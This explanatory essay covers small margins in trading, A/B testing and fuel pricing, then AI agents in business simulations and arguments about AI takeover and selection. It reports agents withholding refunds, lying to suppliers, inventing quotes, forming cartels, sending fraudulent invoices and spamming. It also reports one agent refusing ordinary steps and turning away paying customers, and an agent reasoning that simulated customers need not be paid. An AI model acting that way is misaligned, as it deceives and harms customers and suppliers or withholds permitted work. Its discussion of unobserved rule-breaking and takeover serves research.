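A program sends the messages, so no employee decides whether £1.95 is worth the trouble. People decided whether to build the program and pay for the microwave links, undersea cables and space beside the exchange that make it fast, which involved millions of pounds. That decision was also close to all or nothing. A firm that is consistently 20 millionths of a second too slow loses most of its races, rather than winning slightly less money in each, which puts it in the same position as a company whose rival undercuts it by a cent.

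Such a firm also quickly learns whether its methods work. The prize in a FTSE 100 race typically differs from its average by about £18, so by the test used earlier for a company's prices, the firm needs around 340 wins to tell the average from zero. At 11,400 wins a day, that takes about 15 minutes. Results of races close together are probably related, which would make the true time longer, but still far shorter than the 280 seasons a football coach needed.

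### What the traders leave

Most of the shares traded in races came from firms outside the top six, whose out-of-date offers the fast firms picked off. These slower firms tried to cancel in fewer than 8% of the races they were caught in, compared with 35% for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues guess that by the time a slower firm notices its price is out of date, it has usually already sold. They add that half a tick is small enough for a firm to treat as a cost of doing business. Some firms therefore considered the £1.85 enough to justify a microwave link, while others in the same market gave it little attention.

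Even the racing firms seem to have passed up a small saving. Over 90% of their attempts to buy or sell used a type of order that expires at once if it fails, and the exchange charged a penny for each. An ordinary order followed by a cancellation would have done nearly the same job without the charge. At 2.8 such orders per race, the charges came to about £2,000 a day, or 1.5% of the total prize money. The firms could see the charge in the exchange's price list. They may have had a good reason to pay it, because an ordinary order that fails stays open for an instant, and someone else might trade against it.

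Messages enter the exchange through several gateways with slightly different delays, and in about 4% of races the message that arrived first lost for this reason. A trading firm could improve its odds by sending copies through several gateways from different accounts. Aquilina and colleagues found no sign that any firm did this, and their best guess is that the exchange would easily have noticed. If so, the firms gave up a small gain to avoid a much larger risk.

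### Testing a change of a tenth of a percent

Most online experiments, often called A/B tests, are simpler than eBay's comparisons of regions with and without advertisements. A website shows a random half of its visitors a new version of a page and compares their behavior with that of the other half. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) lists Amazon, Google, Netflix, Uber and about ten other companies that have invested in such tests. As early as 2013, Microsoft reported that its search engine Bing had over 250 tests running on a typical day, with almost every user in about 15 of them at once. Software shut down the most harmful ones.

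The best public record of the results also comes from Bing. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 1,466 tests with an average of 19.4 million users each. Its main measure is the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. People in the industry value a 1% improvement in this measure at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a 0.1% improvement justifies a lot of engineering.

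Detecting it is difficult, because users differ so much that one half of them will always do slightly better by luck. In the average Bing test, this noise gave the estimate a standard error of 0.029%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of users. To have an 80% chance of passing the usual test for statistical significance, an improvement has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. A test therefore needs roughly

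19.4 million × (2.8 × 0.029% ÷ improvement)² users.

A test needs about 130,000 users to detect an improvement of 1%. It needs 13 million to detect one of 0.1%, which Bing can manage, and 1.3 billion to detect one of 0.01%, as many as in 66 average tests.

If a 1% improvement is worth $300 million, a 0.01% improvement is worth $3 million. Bing would want that gain but can rarely detect it. Azevedo and colleagues quote a remark that Google was dissatisfied with its traffic even at 10 billion searches a month. Adding users to a test exposes more people to a change that may be harmful, so a company can also try to make its measurements less noisy, as *Variance Weighted Estimators to Improve Sensitivity in Online Experiments* proposes.

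Firms that don't test ideas usually rely on judgment. Engineers at Bing found it very hard to predict which ideas would work, and Azevedo and colleagues estimate that the average idea made search slightly worse. *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021), a post by the online clothing retailer Stitch Fix, also describes an agency problem at companies where the team that assesses an idea has a reason to find that it succeeded, because bonuses depend on the outcome. A randomized test leaves that team less room to decide what the result was.

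### A few large successes

Most of the measured effects at Bing were tiny, and the middle half fell within a range 0.036 percentage points wide. If none of the ideas had made any difference, noise with a standard error of 0.029% would have produced a range of about 0.039 points, so a typical result looked much like chance. The best result, however, was a 1.5% improvement, at least 15 standard errors from zero even if it came from the noisiest test in the sample.

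Azevedo and colleagues describe this pattern with a power law, in which the share of ideas better than some size s is proportional to

s^(−α).

They estimated α at about 1.15 for Bing's main measure, which means that an idea ten times as good is only about 14 times as rare. If α were 3, such an idea would be 1,000 times as rare, and the best ideas would add little to the total gains. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a newsletter article, quotes a later version of the study in which the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of all past gains.

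A company that expects its progress to come from thousands of tiny improvements needs enormous tests to detect them. If most of the progress comes from a few big improvements, smaller tests will detect those, and the company can use the spare users to try more ideas. The model's dividing line between the two approaches is an α of 3, and Bing was well on the side that favors many small tests.

Bing is one of the most careful measurers of small gains in the world, but it seems to have missed a fairly large gain in how it chose what to test. It had been running larger tests than it needed to and rejecting some ideas before testing them. Azevedo and colleagues estimated that it could run 20% more tests by dropping this screening, and in their model the total gain rises almost in proportion to the number of tests. Microsoft would have received that gain and could have learned of it from its own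 archive of past results. However, the model treats tests as free, although someone has to write the code for each extra idea.

A company that adopts every change with a positive test result will also adopt many whose measured gains were due to chance, especially when the gains are small. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains how to correct for this by using the results of all the tests to adjust the estimate for each one. With Bing's figures, this correction should reduce a measured improvement of 0.03% to almost nothing but barely change the 1.5% improvement.

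The measure may not be quite what the company wants to improve. Bing's engineers cared more about whether people kept using the site over the long run, but one of the two long-run measures had a standard error of 0.158%. Detecting a given percentage change in it would take about 30 times as many users, so the engineers based most decisions on short-run measures, pursuing small gains in a proxy for their goal. If a change raises the short-run measure by 0.05% and lowers long-run use by 0.05%, the test may detect the rise but will not detect the fall.

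### Prices that change several times a day

Supermarket chains that charge one price in every store could learn something from German gas stations, which charge different prices at different hours. Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, used price records from about 14,000 stations on 15 weekdays in February 2026. The average price of a liter was €1.879 between 7 and 8 in the morning and €1.781 between 7 and 8 in the evening. Siemroth's explanation is that morning commuters have to fill up wherever they are, while evening customers can shop around. In the model, two competing stations each charge

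price = cost + τ/λ,

where λ is the share of customers who compare prices and τ measures how much those customers dislike driving to the other station.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how much stations gain by charging different prices at different hours. Siemroth assumes a cost of €1.50 a liter and that everyone compares prices in the cheapest hour, which implies that 74% do so in the most expensive one. If stations sell equal amounts in these two hours, they receive an average of €1.830 a liter with separate prices and would receive €1.823 with a single price. Customers pay the difference of 0.7 cents a liter, which is about 2% of the stations' margin over cost. The gain over a whole day would be smaller, because prices differ most between these two hours.

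Nobody seems to have published a good count of how often pricing software changes a price. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021) reports that many German petrol stations change their prices several times a day. It also reports that changes within a day are fairly rare in New South Wales, Australia, although stations there may change prices at any time. Western Australia allows only one change a day. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), events such as a competitor's price change often trigger the software, so there may be no fixed interval to report.

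Repricing this often by hand would be tedious, and Harrington (2024) points out that the complexity of gasoline pricing makes it a natural market for outside software companies. Such software became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the method in an article with the same main title.

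The stations did not disclose whether they used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in four habits: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two habits changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their prices, so the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict whether a station adopted.

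Adopting automated pricing raised margins by about 15%. If a fuel station earns 8 cents on a liter that sells for €1.80, a 15% increase adds 1.2 cents, which is less than 1% of the price. A station that sells 200,000 liters a month would earn another €2,400 a month.

The rest of the evidence suggests that the software did not raise margins by finding small pricing errors that managers had overlooked. As Harrington quotes the result, margins rose only at stations that had a local competitor, and in markets with two or three stations they rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put the increase in those markets at almost 40%, compared with similar markets where nobody had adopted. Assad's earlier working paper had lower estimates, of 9% for stations with a local competitor and 28% for two-station markets where both adopted.

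If the software mainly corrected pricing errors, stations without competitors should have gained too. Their margins did not rise, perhaps because their managers already had prices about right and the remaining loss was second-order. In local markets where every station adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once. A station that expects this has little reason to cut its price, so all of them can charge more. Most of the measured gain therefore seems to have come from weaker competition, at drivers' expense. But stations without competitors might have used the software to sell more at the same margin, which the study could not have detected because Germany publishes stations' prices but not their sales.

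### When a small gain is worth collecting

In all three cases a firm pays once for a system and then uses it many times. If N is the number of times a gain comes up, g its average size, c the cost of each decision and F the cost of the system, collecting it is profitable when

N × (g − c) > F.

For the most successful trading firm in London, N was about 2.8 million a year on that exchange alone, and c was perhaps a few pence. For the shop with the underpriced batteries, the trial cost $75 and would have brought in $40 in its first year. A chain of 1,000 such shops could run the same trial in one shop and gain about $40,000 a year from the others, with the same gain on each pack of batteries.

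Automation also lowers c because, once the program is running, nobody has to give up a weekend to collect the next £1.85, and no cutter loses pay because of it. Most of the obstacles in the field experiments arose because a person had to remember, believe or agree to something each time or in each firm. The owners still have to agree on the system, but only once.

Besides repetition, a firm needs differences to learn from. American supermarket chains sell millions of items but have few such differences because they charge the same price for an item everywhere. A trading firm learns within seconds what a race was worth, and Bing creates the differences it needs by showing people different pages. A firm also needs a measure that it trusts. Profit on a trade is one, while Bing's share of successful searches is a substitute that responds quickly. Where a firm can't measure its goal well, automation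 would let it pursue a small gain in something else just as easily.

None of this shows how common it is for firms to act on small margins. Economists and regulators study high-frequency trading because tiny gains matter so much there, and Azevedo and colleagues could analyze 1,466 tests only because Microsoft had built a system to run them. German gas stations change their prices often and publicly enough to be worth studying. A random sample of business decisions would include very few like these. Even on the London exchange, a handful of firms did most of the racing, and most of the others they traded with did not pursue the half tick.

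## AI agents running businesses

Trading programs and gasoline pricing software are designed to capture gains that people identified in advance. Researchers have also let AI models make the business decisions themselves and told them to earn as much as they can. A model has no free time to protect or friends to favor, so most of the agency problems that complicate the evidence from firms disappear.

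### One vending machine for a year

The best-known test is *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. It gives a model $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make money. The model looks for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

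In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and cooperate, but each has its own score. An Arena balance depends on the rivals, so it isn't comparable with a solo balance. Press reports often confuse the two. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both present Claude Opus 5's solo balance of $11,182 as a result against competitors.

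The instructions tell the model that its primary goal is to maximize profits and its bank balance, and that it will be "judged solely" on the final balance. A model that keeps a customer's $3.50 is therefore following them. The test can show whether a model pursues such a goal down to very small sums, but it is much weaker evidence about models with other goals, such as one simply asked to run a good shop.

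Many models realize that the customers are simulated. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could justifiably skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

Wording matters in simpler experiments too. In 2024 the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in a simulated market with few sellers. The models soon charged more than competing sellers should, although nobody had told them to cooperate, and innocent-looking changes to their instructions substantially changed how much more they charged. But wording can't explain everything in Vending-Bench, because models have behaved very differently under the same instructions.

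### Refunds of a few dollars

In February 2026 Andon tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Inc. reports that the model offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then thought it over and didn't send the money. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* says the model's reason was that every dollar mattered. Opus 4.6 made an average profit of about $7,500 in its solo runs, so the refund was worth roughly 0.05% of a year's profit, the same share the shop owner would gain by charging five cents more for batteries.

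As with the batteries, small sums can add up if they recur often. The fan site Claude World quotes the model's review of its year, which listed "refund avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. If it saved $300, that was 4% of the profit. The figure is rough, since models often report past prices incorrectly and may do the same with refunds.

Andon ran a larger comparison in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 played six Arena games against Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic reports that over the six games, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying about $109 a game, compared with about $1.42 for Opus 5. If customers asked both models for similar amounts, Opus 5 kept an extra $108 or so per game, a little over 1% of the balances that models reached in later Arena games.

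The customers would have received this money, and the model could read the amount in their emails. It could keep the money by doing nothing, as Bernard Arnault did with his $77. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would save both money and tokens (pieces of text that cost money to process), and that there was no clear penalty.

A model should do some work for $3.50, even after counting the cost of its computing. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of running Claude Opus 5.5 for a simulated year at $476. Spread over 3,000 to 6,000 messages, that is 8 to 16 cents each, so 20 messages about a $3.50 refund would cost less than the refund.

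Negotiations with suppliers are better evidence of effort. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price, which saved 35 cents a can, or 26%. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler whose price was $2.55 to match $2.45, then told a different supplier that it already had the lower price. The false price was 10 cents, or 4%, below the wholesaler's.

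These first-order gains would come at the supplier's expense, and the model can check them against a quoted price. For one email, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results, product by product, as its last distributor's prices.

### A cent below the agreed price

Models in the Arena also compete over single cents. Fable 5 complained of "penny wars" while considering whether to propose a price-fixing agreement to a rival. Vending Times reports that in the July games GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi.

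When an AI agent undercuts a competitor by one cent, the gain is large, so the price cut is weak evidence that agents act on tiny margins. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Suppose two machines sell the same soda, which costs each of them $1.00, and their operators agree to charge $2.50. With 100 customers a week, each machine sells 50 cans and earns $75. If one operator cuts its price to $2.49 and takes all the customers, it earns $149, nearly double its previous profit, at least until the other operator notices.

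The price agreements also involve large gains. After one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. On a soda that costs $1.00 and sold for $2.00, that would raise the profit per can from $1.00 to $1.68. Whether a model joins a cartel is therefore evidence about what it will do for money, but hardly any evidence about whether it would do the same for a small gain.

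The cartels do help with another problem in the evidence from firms, which is distinguishing gains that nobody noticed from gains that somebody turned down. A model writes out much of its reasoning, so researchers can often see that it considered an option. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. If the written reasoning is reasonably accurate, Opus 5.5 turned down gains it had noticed, even though its instructions mentioned only the balance.

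Models have declined to collude for different reasons. An older one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. When Opus 4.8 rejected a cartel, it usually cited the risk of being caught, and in one case it called the idea "risky and probably against the rules". A model that declines for that reason might collude if it concluded that nobody would punish it.

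Fable 5 is harder to classify because it lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon's staff tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that it avoided misconduct that was easy to detect rather than misconduct that did the most harm.

### Do the models that take small sums earn more?

The table gives average balances from solo runs only. The behavior comes from both versions.

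| Model and date of test | Average solo balance | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | $8,018 | Withheld refunds, lied to suppliers, organized a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Well below the $10,937 of Opus 4.7 | No deception found, joined some cartels |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Below Opus 4.7 | Lied to a supplier, started cartels |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | $11,182 | Paid almost no refunds, invented quotes, joined or proposed cartels |
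| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | $9,619 | Paid refunds, undercut a minimum price it had proposed |
| GPT-6 Astra, by September 2026 | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol, September 2026 | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7, September 2026 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

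GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance and, by Andon Labs' account, never lied. If taking every small sum were the way to a high balance, the least scrupulous models should have led instead. A false price counted as a lie only if the model had the true one in front of it, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

Astra finished first without the small gains that lying can bring, and GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, earned $1,087 less. Astra's record doesn't show that it passed up other small gains, since an honest buyer can still haggle over every cent.

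The weaker results of two better-behaved Claude models are not good evidence that good behavior costs money. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding and earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5, but those earnings come from solo runs, where there is nobody to collude with, so the change can't have caused the difference. Andon's post on Opus 4.8 has the subtitle "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", but that model did badly for reasons that had little to do with honesty.

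### The large sums they missed

Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". That is more than most models have at the end of the year and over 80 times what Opus 5 saved on refunds in an average game. Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained, and it often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena it charged much more for a Coke than its competitors did and kept that price after sales had stopped, writing about "premium positioning".

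Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It earned less at its highest reasoning effort setting than at a lower one. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled its context window, so it had to condense its records more than twice as often and forgot more. The extra reasoning may therefore have reduced its earnings, just as a firm can lose money by spending too many hours looking for suppliers.

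Better models avoid the worst of these mistakes but still miss most of the available money. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, cites Andon's estimate on its *Vending-Bench 2* page that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in a year. GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 is about a quarter of that. The estimate may be too high, but even if the true figure were $31,500, the best model would have reached only about half of it.

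According to Andon Labs, the models that do well work steadily all year and find good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. So an agent that searches well could probably earn the missing thousands. It could find them by asking more suppliers for quotes and tracking which slots sell out.

The same agents can therefore hold on to $3.50 while missing a gain of $40,000. How easily an agent can see a gain seems to matter more than its size. One likely reason they miss the larger gain is that they would have to find the better supplier online and don't know what it would charge, whereas the $3.50 is stated in an email. The retail chains that charged the same price in every store had a similar problem, because their records contained too few price differences to show what they were losing.

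If that explanation is right, the thousands of dollars the models missed are a poor guide to how much a more capable model would miss. The models are improving quickly. The best solo balance on the leaderboard nearly doubled between Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, and the balances of Grok models rose from $35 to $10,537 in four versions.

### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon had already tested a real shop in 2025, in a trial called Project Vend. A Claude model ran a small store in Anthropic's office, and people did the physical work for an hourly fee. The model's published instructions told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online. The model replied that it would keep the request in mind, and it missed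 a profit of up to $85, before delivery and labor.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Another machine went to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where, according to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock. They tried harder than any simulated customer had, and an agent that would haggle with a supplier over ten cents might still give everything away to a customer with a convincing story.

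Andon has since given agents larger businesses to run. One runs a café in Stockholm and controls its lease and budget. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported favorably on the first two weeks, which is too short to tell whether a café makes money. The agent that runs a shop in San Francisco was doing badly by September 2026. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarizes a report by a journalist who found no customers, nothing useful for sale and a business losing money fast.

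### Sleeping, spamming and spending

Other trials let the agents decide how to make money as well as how to run the business. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, a model had 24 hours to grow an existing phone app as much as possible. The model made 1,129 calls to its software tools, and its cash fell from $350 to $250.50. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

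Bottleneck Labs then repeated the trial with seven leading models, giving each $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and that Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The researchers canceled the invoices at once.

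Almost every agent also chose to sleep for most of the trial, and one called Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. An agent that takes every useful step should not sleep this long while any remain. Perhaps the models were waiting for replies, or could not think of anything else useful to do. They had earned nothing, so they had not reached a comfortable target, which is where a satisficing firm would stop.

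Sleep does save money on computing. The seven agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent $360 on everything else. For agents like these, a gain of a few cents would not cover the computing cost of making a decision. It is unclear whether the agents took that into account, since their instructions were about making money and the researchers paid for the computing.

### Fifteen businesses, fifteen losses

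The most careful trial of this kind is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on November 30, 2026. Three models each started five businesses of their own invention, with $1,000, a bank account and a website for each business, and no human help. They could not send unsolicited messages and had to deliver within 24 hours. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses showed losses, from $18 for Exhibit Volume to $503 for Same Day Funeral Programs.

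The businesses made 12 sales between them and lost $2,742 in total. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the averages:

| Model | Average loss per business | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 | $128 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and asked for human help 21 times, although none was available. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too literally. Andon concluded that Astra had worked out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy.

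A business that spent nothing would have finished at zero, ahead of all 15. If Astra expected every attempt to lose money, the $65 of advertising was a mistake, and if it expected some to succeed, it should not have turned buyers away. The three-day trial also favored caution, because a business rarely recovers its advertising costs that quickly.

Fable 5.2 tried harder and had a fairly large gain available. Its costs were about $1,710, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Its 11 sales imply roughly 650 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, so Fable would nearly have broken even if the extra orders cost nothing to fill. It could count clicks and sales as they happened, but 11 sales in three days are too few to show which website changes would help.

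Fable 5.2 also gave up a small advantage on purpose. It refused to invent a date of birth when a sign-up form asked for one, calling that "a false statement about identity". Gemini 4 Neon twice invented one and continued.

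## Arguments from firms to AI agents

The models in these trials sometimes pursued a few dollars while overlooking thousands. More capable models may behave differently, and several writers have tried to predict how by reasoning from the behavior of firms. Some conclude that AI systems will be less dangerous than people fear, and others that competition will make them more dangerous.

### If corporations have not destroyed us

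Grace sets out the usual case for expecting superhuman AI to cause a catastrophe, then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. A shortened version runs:

1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behavior is valuable.
2. The outcome it wants would probably be disastrous for people. A corporation that maximizes revenue might do well for a while, then gather enough influence to harm society openly.
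3. Corporations can do far more than any individual, so they could take control of the future, either quickly or by slowly accumulating resources.
4. The future is therefore very likely to be bad.

Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion. Corporations do seek power and cause real problems, but people have mostly kept those problems under control. Perhaps that is because corporations consist of humans, or are not clever or coherent enough. If so, Grace argues, the original argument needs a premise that AI systems differ in that respect. Grace still considers AI catastrophe a reasonable concern, but does not see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

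The comparison with firms is weak evidence by itself about whether AI agents would act on small margins, because a supermarket chain that has never tried to seize a country may, like Yudkowsky's easygoing friend, never have had the chance.

One reply to Grace is that no corporation has a clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Two million employees are only about one in 4,000 of the world's people, and each new hire makes a company harder to coordinate. AI developers, however, can keep building more capable systems until one of those systems could take over. The counterargument is that people will also have better defenses by then, including other AI systems, so a takeover will require more capability than it would today.

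*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives a more detailed reply. A corporation does much better than an individual on work that it can divide among many people, such as designing an airliner. Its advantage is much smaller at Go, where in 2010 even a company the size of Microsoft could have done little more than let its best player choose the moves. The article describes business strategy as more like Go. An outsider can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, which should not be possible with a superintelligence.

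The people in a corporation have their own interests. If a company had a rival's chief executive killed, shareholders would get much of the benefit, while the people who arranged it would risk prison. Arbital notes that corporations pursue survival and resources only some of the time, and may let a competitor get ahead because their executives are lazy. A superintelligent AI could run many copies of itself that all wanted the same thing, and could think much faster than any company.

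These differences are good reasons not to infer that a superintelligence would be as harmless as a corporation, but they do not show that AI agents will be coherent. Grace accepts that agents face some pressure to become more coherent, but points out that nobody knows how strong it is or where it leads. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It might notice a problem with oranges and pears and decide to value them equally, but its preferences would still go in a circle.

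Governments may be a better comparison than corporations, because they are the most powerful organizations people have created. Some have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have seized enough power to bring disaster on millions of people. Governments would also stop a company from acquiring nuclear weapons, so corporations have a better record partly because governments restrain them. Still, no government has ever ruled everyone. All this evidence also concerns very large gains, and a government that would go to war over a province might still ignore a small saving on office supplies.

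### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. The first premise is that competition between companies and between countries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behavior that helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this.

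Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when it expects to go unnoticed. Even if it seldom does, it gains each time the crime pays and nobody notices, so Hendrycks expects agents like it to outperform law-abiding ones. This assumes that the AI is good at judging when it will get caught.

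Even a tiny advantage could matter if AI generations are short. Suppose the less scrupulous AI leaves 0.05% more copies in each generation. Its numbers relative to its rival's double after

ln 2 / 0.0005 ≈ 1,400 generations.

That takes 1,400 years if a generation is a new model released once a year, but it would take about two months if agents copied and modified themselves every hour. In a small population, though, luck would probably matter more than a 0.05% advantage.

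Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the three basic conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) matches these conditions to current practice. Developers change the training, build new models from old ones, and direct more funding and users to models with high test scores.

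AI systems meet the second condition, that good practices persist, much better than firms do. The Indian weaving plants often lost good practices when a manager left, but copying a program preserves all of it. Winter's condition that successful firms grow is less certain to hold for AI, because an AI that earns a lot of money gets no extra copies unless someone decides to make them.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) describe a small experiment on selection. They gave 20 copies of a Claude model slightly different instructions and had them solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 a round. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

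In a market that fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another market charged one unit per token of output and nothing for wrong answers. Average output there fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell to 10% because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so none could have been trying to earn more. Like the drivers in Alchian's example, they ended up doing what the market rewarded without planning to.

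Part of the rise in accuracy may have had another cause, because accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% when Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, though that increase could have been due to chance.

The experiment is evidence of fast selection on large margins. At first, the average agent in the second market lost 209 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. Saving one token a round would not have kept it solvent any longer, although it might have raised the agent slightly in the ranking used to choose whose instructions to copy.

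In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the three conditions but think it resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. Developers choose which systems to copy and release, and they can choose obedient ones. Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, though, because developers can also choose dangerous systems, as an army might.

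Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers and regulators punish airlines for accidents. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate because it has so many uses. They also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems that reproduced without human supervision would be a grave danger.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that breeding can go wrong too, because developers can test only what a system does and may miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of catching it. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators need a measurable threshold for when a system's capacity to evolve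 requires special controls.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a setting in which helping people reduces an AI's growth, but people can give extra resources to systems they prefer. Selection can then favor a mixture of helpful and self-interested behavior. If people are not accurate enough in choosing which systems to reward, selection favors no helpfulness.

Suppose helping people reduces an AI's growth by 2%, and a reward increases it by 10%. If people correctly identify helpful and unhelpful systems a share q of the time, helping pays only if

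10% × (2q − 1) > 2%,

which means q must be above 60%. If helping cost only 0.05%, q would need to be just above 50%, barely better than guessing. In this example, then, people can prevent selfishness that brings small gains even if they are not very good at detecting it.

### What research on agency problems can add

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson criticized a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems gain influence while working for people and eventually take control. Hanson argued that this is an agency problem, and that nothing in economists' large literature on such problems suggests losses anywhere near that size.

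In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined this argument. The key quantity is the agency rent, which is what an agent gets beyond the minimum needed for it to do the job. Suppose an AI needs $1,000 of computing a month for its work but uses $1,200, because its owner can't tell how much the work requires. The extra $200 is the rent if the AI uses it for its own purposes.

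Rents tend to be higher when a task is complex and hard to monitor, and lower when the owner can choose among competing agents. More intelligent AI systems may be harder to monitor, but people can copy an AI far more easily than they can train another worker, so competition among agents may be stronger.

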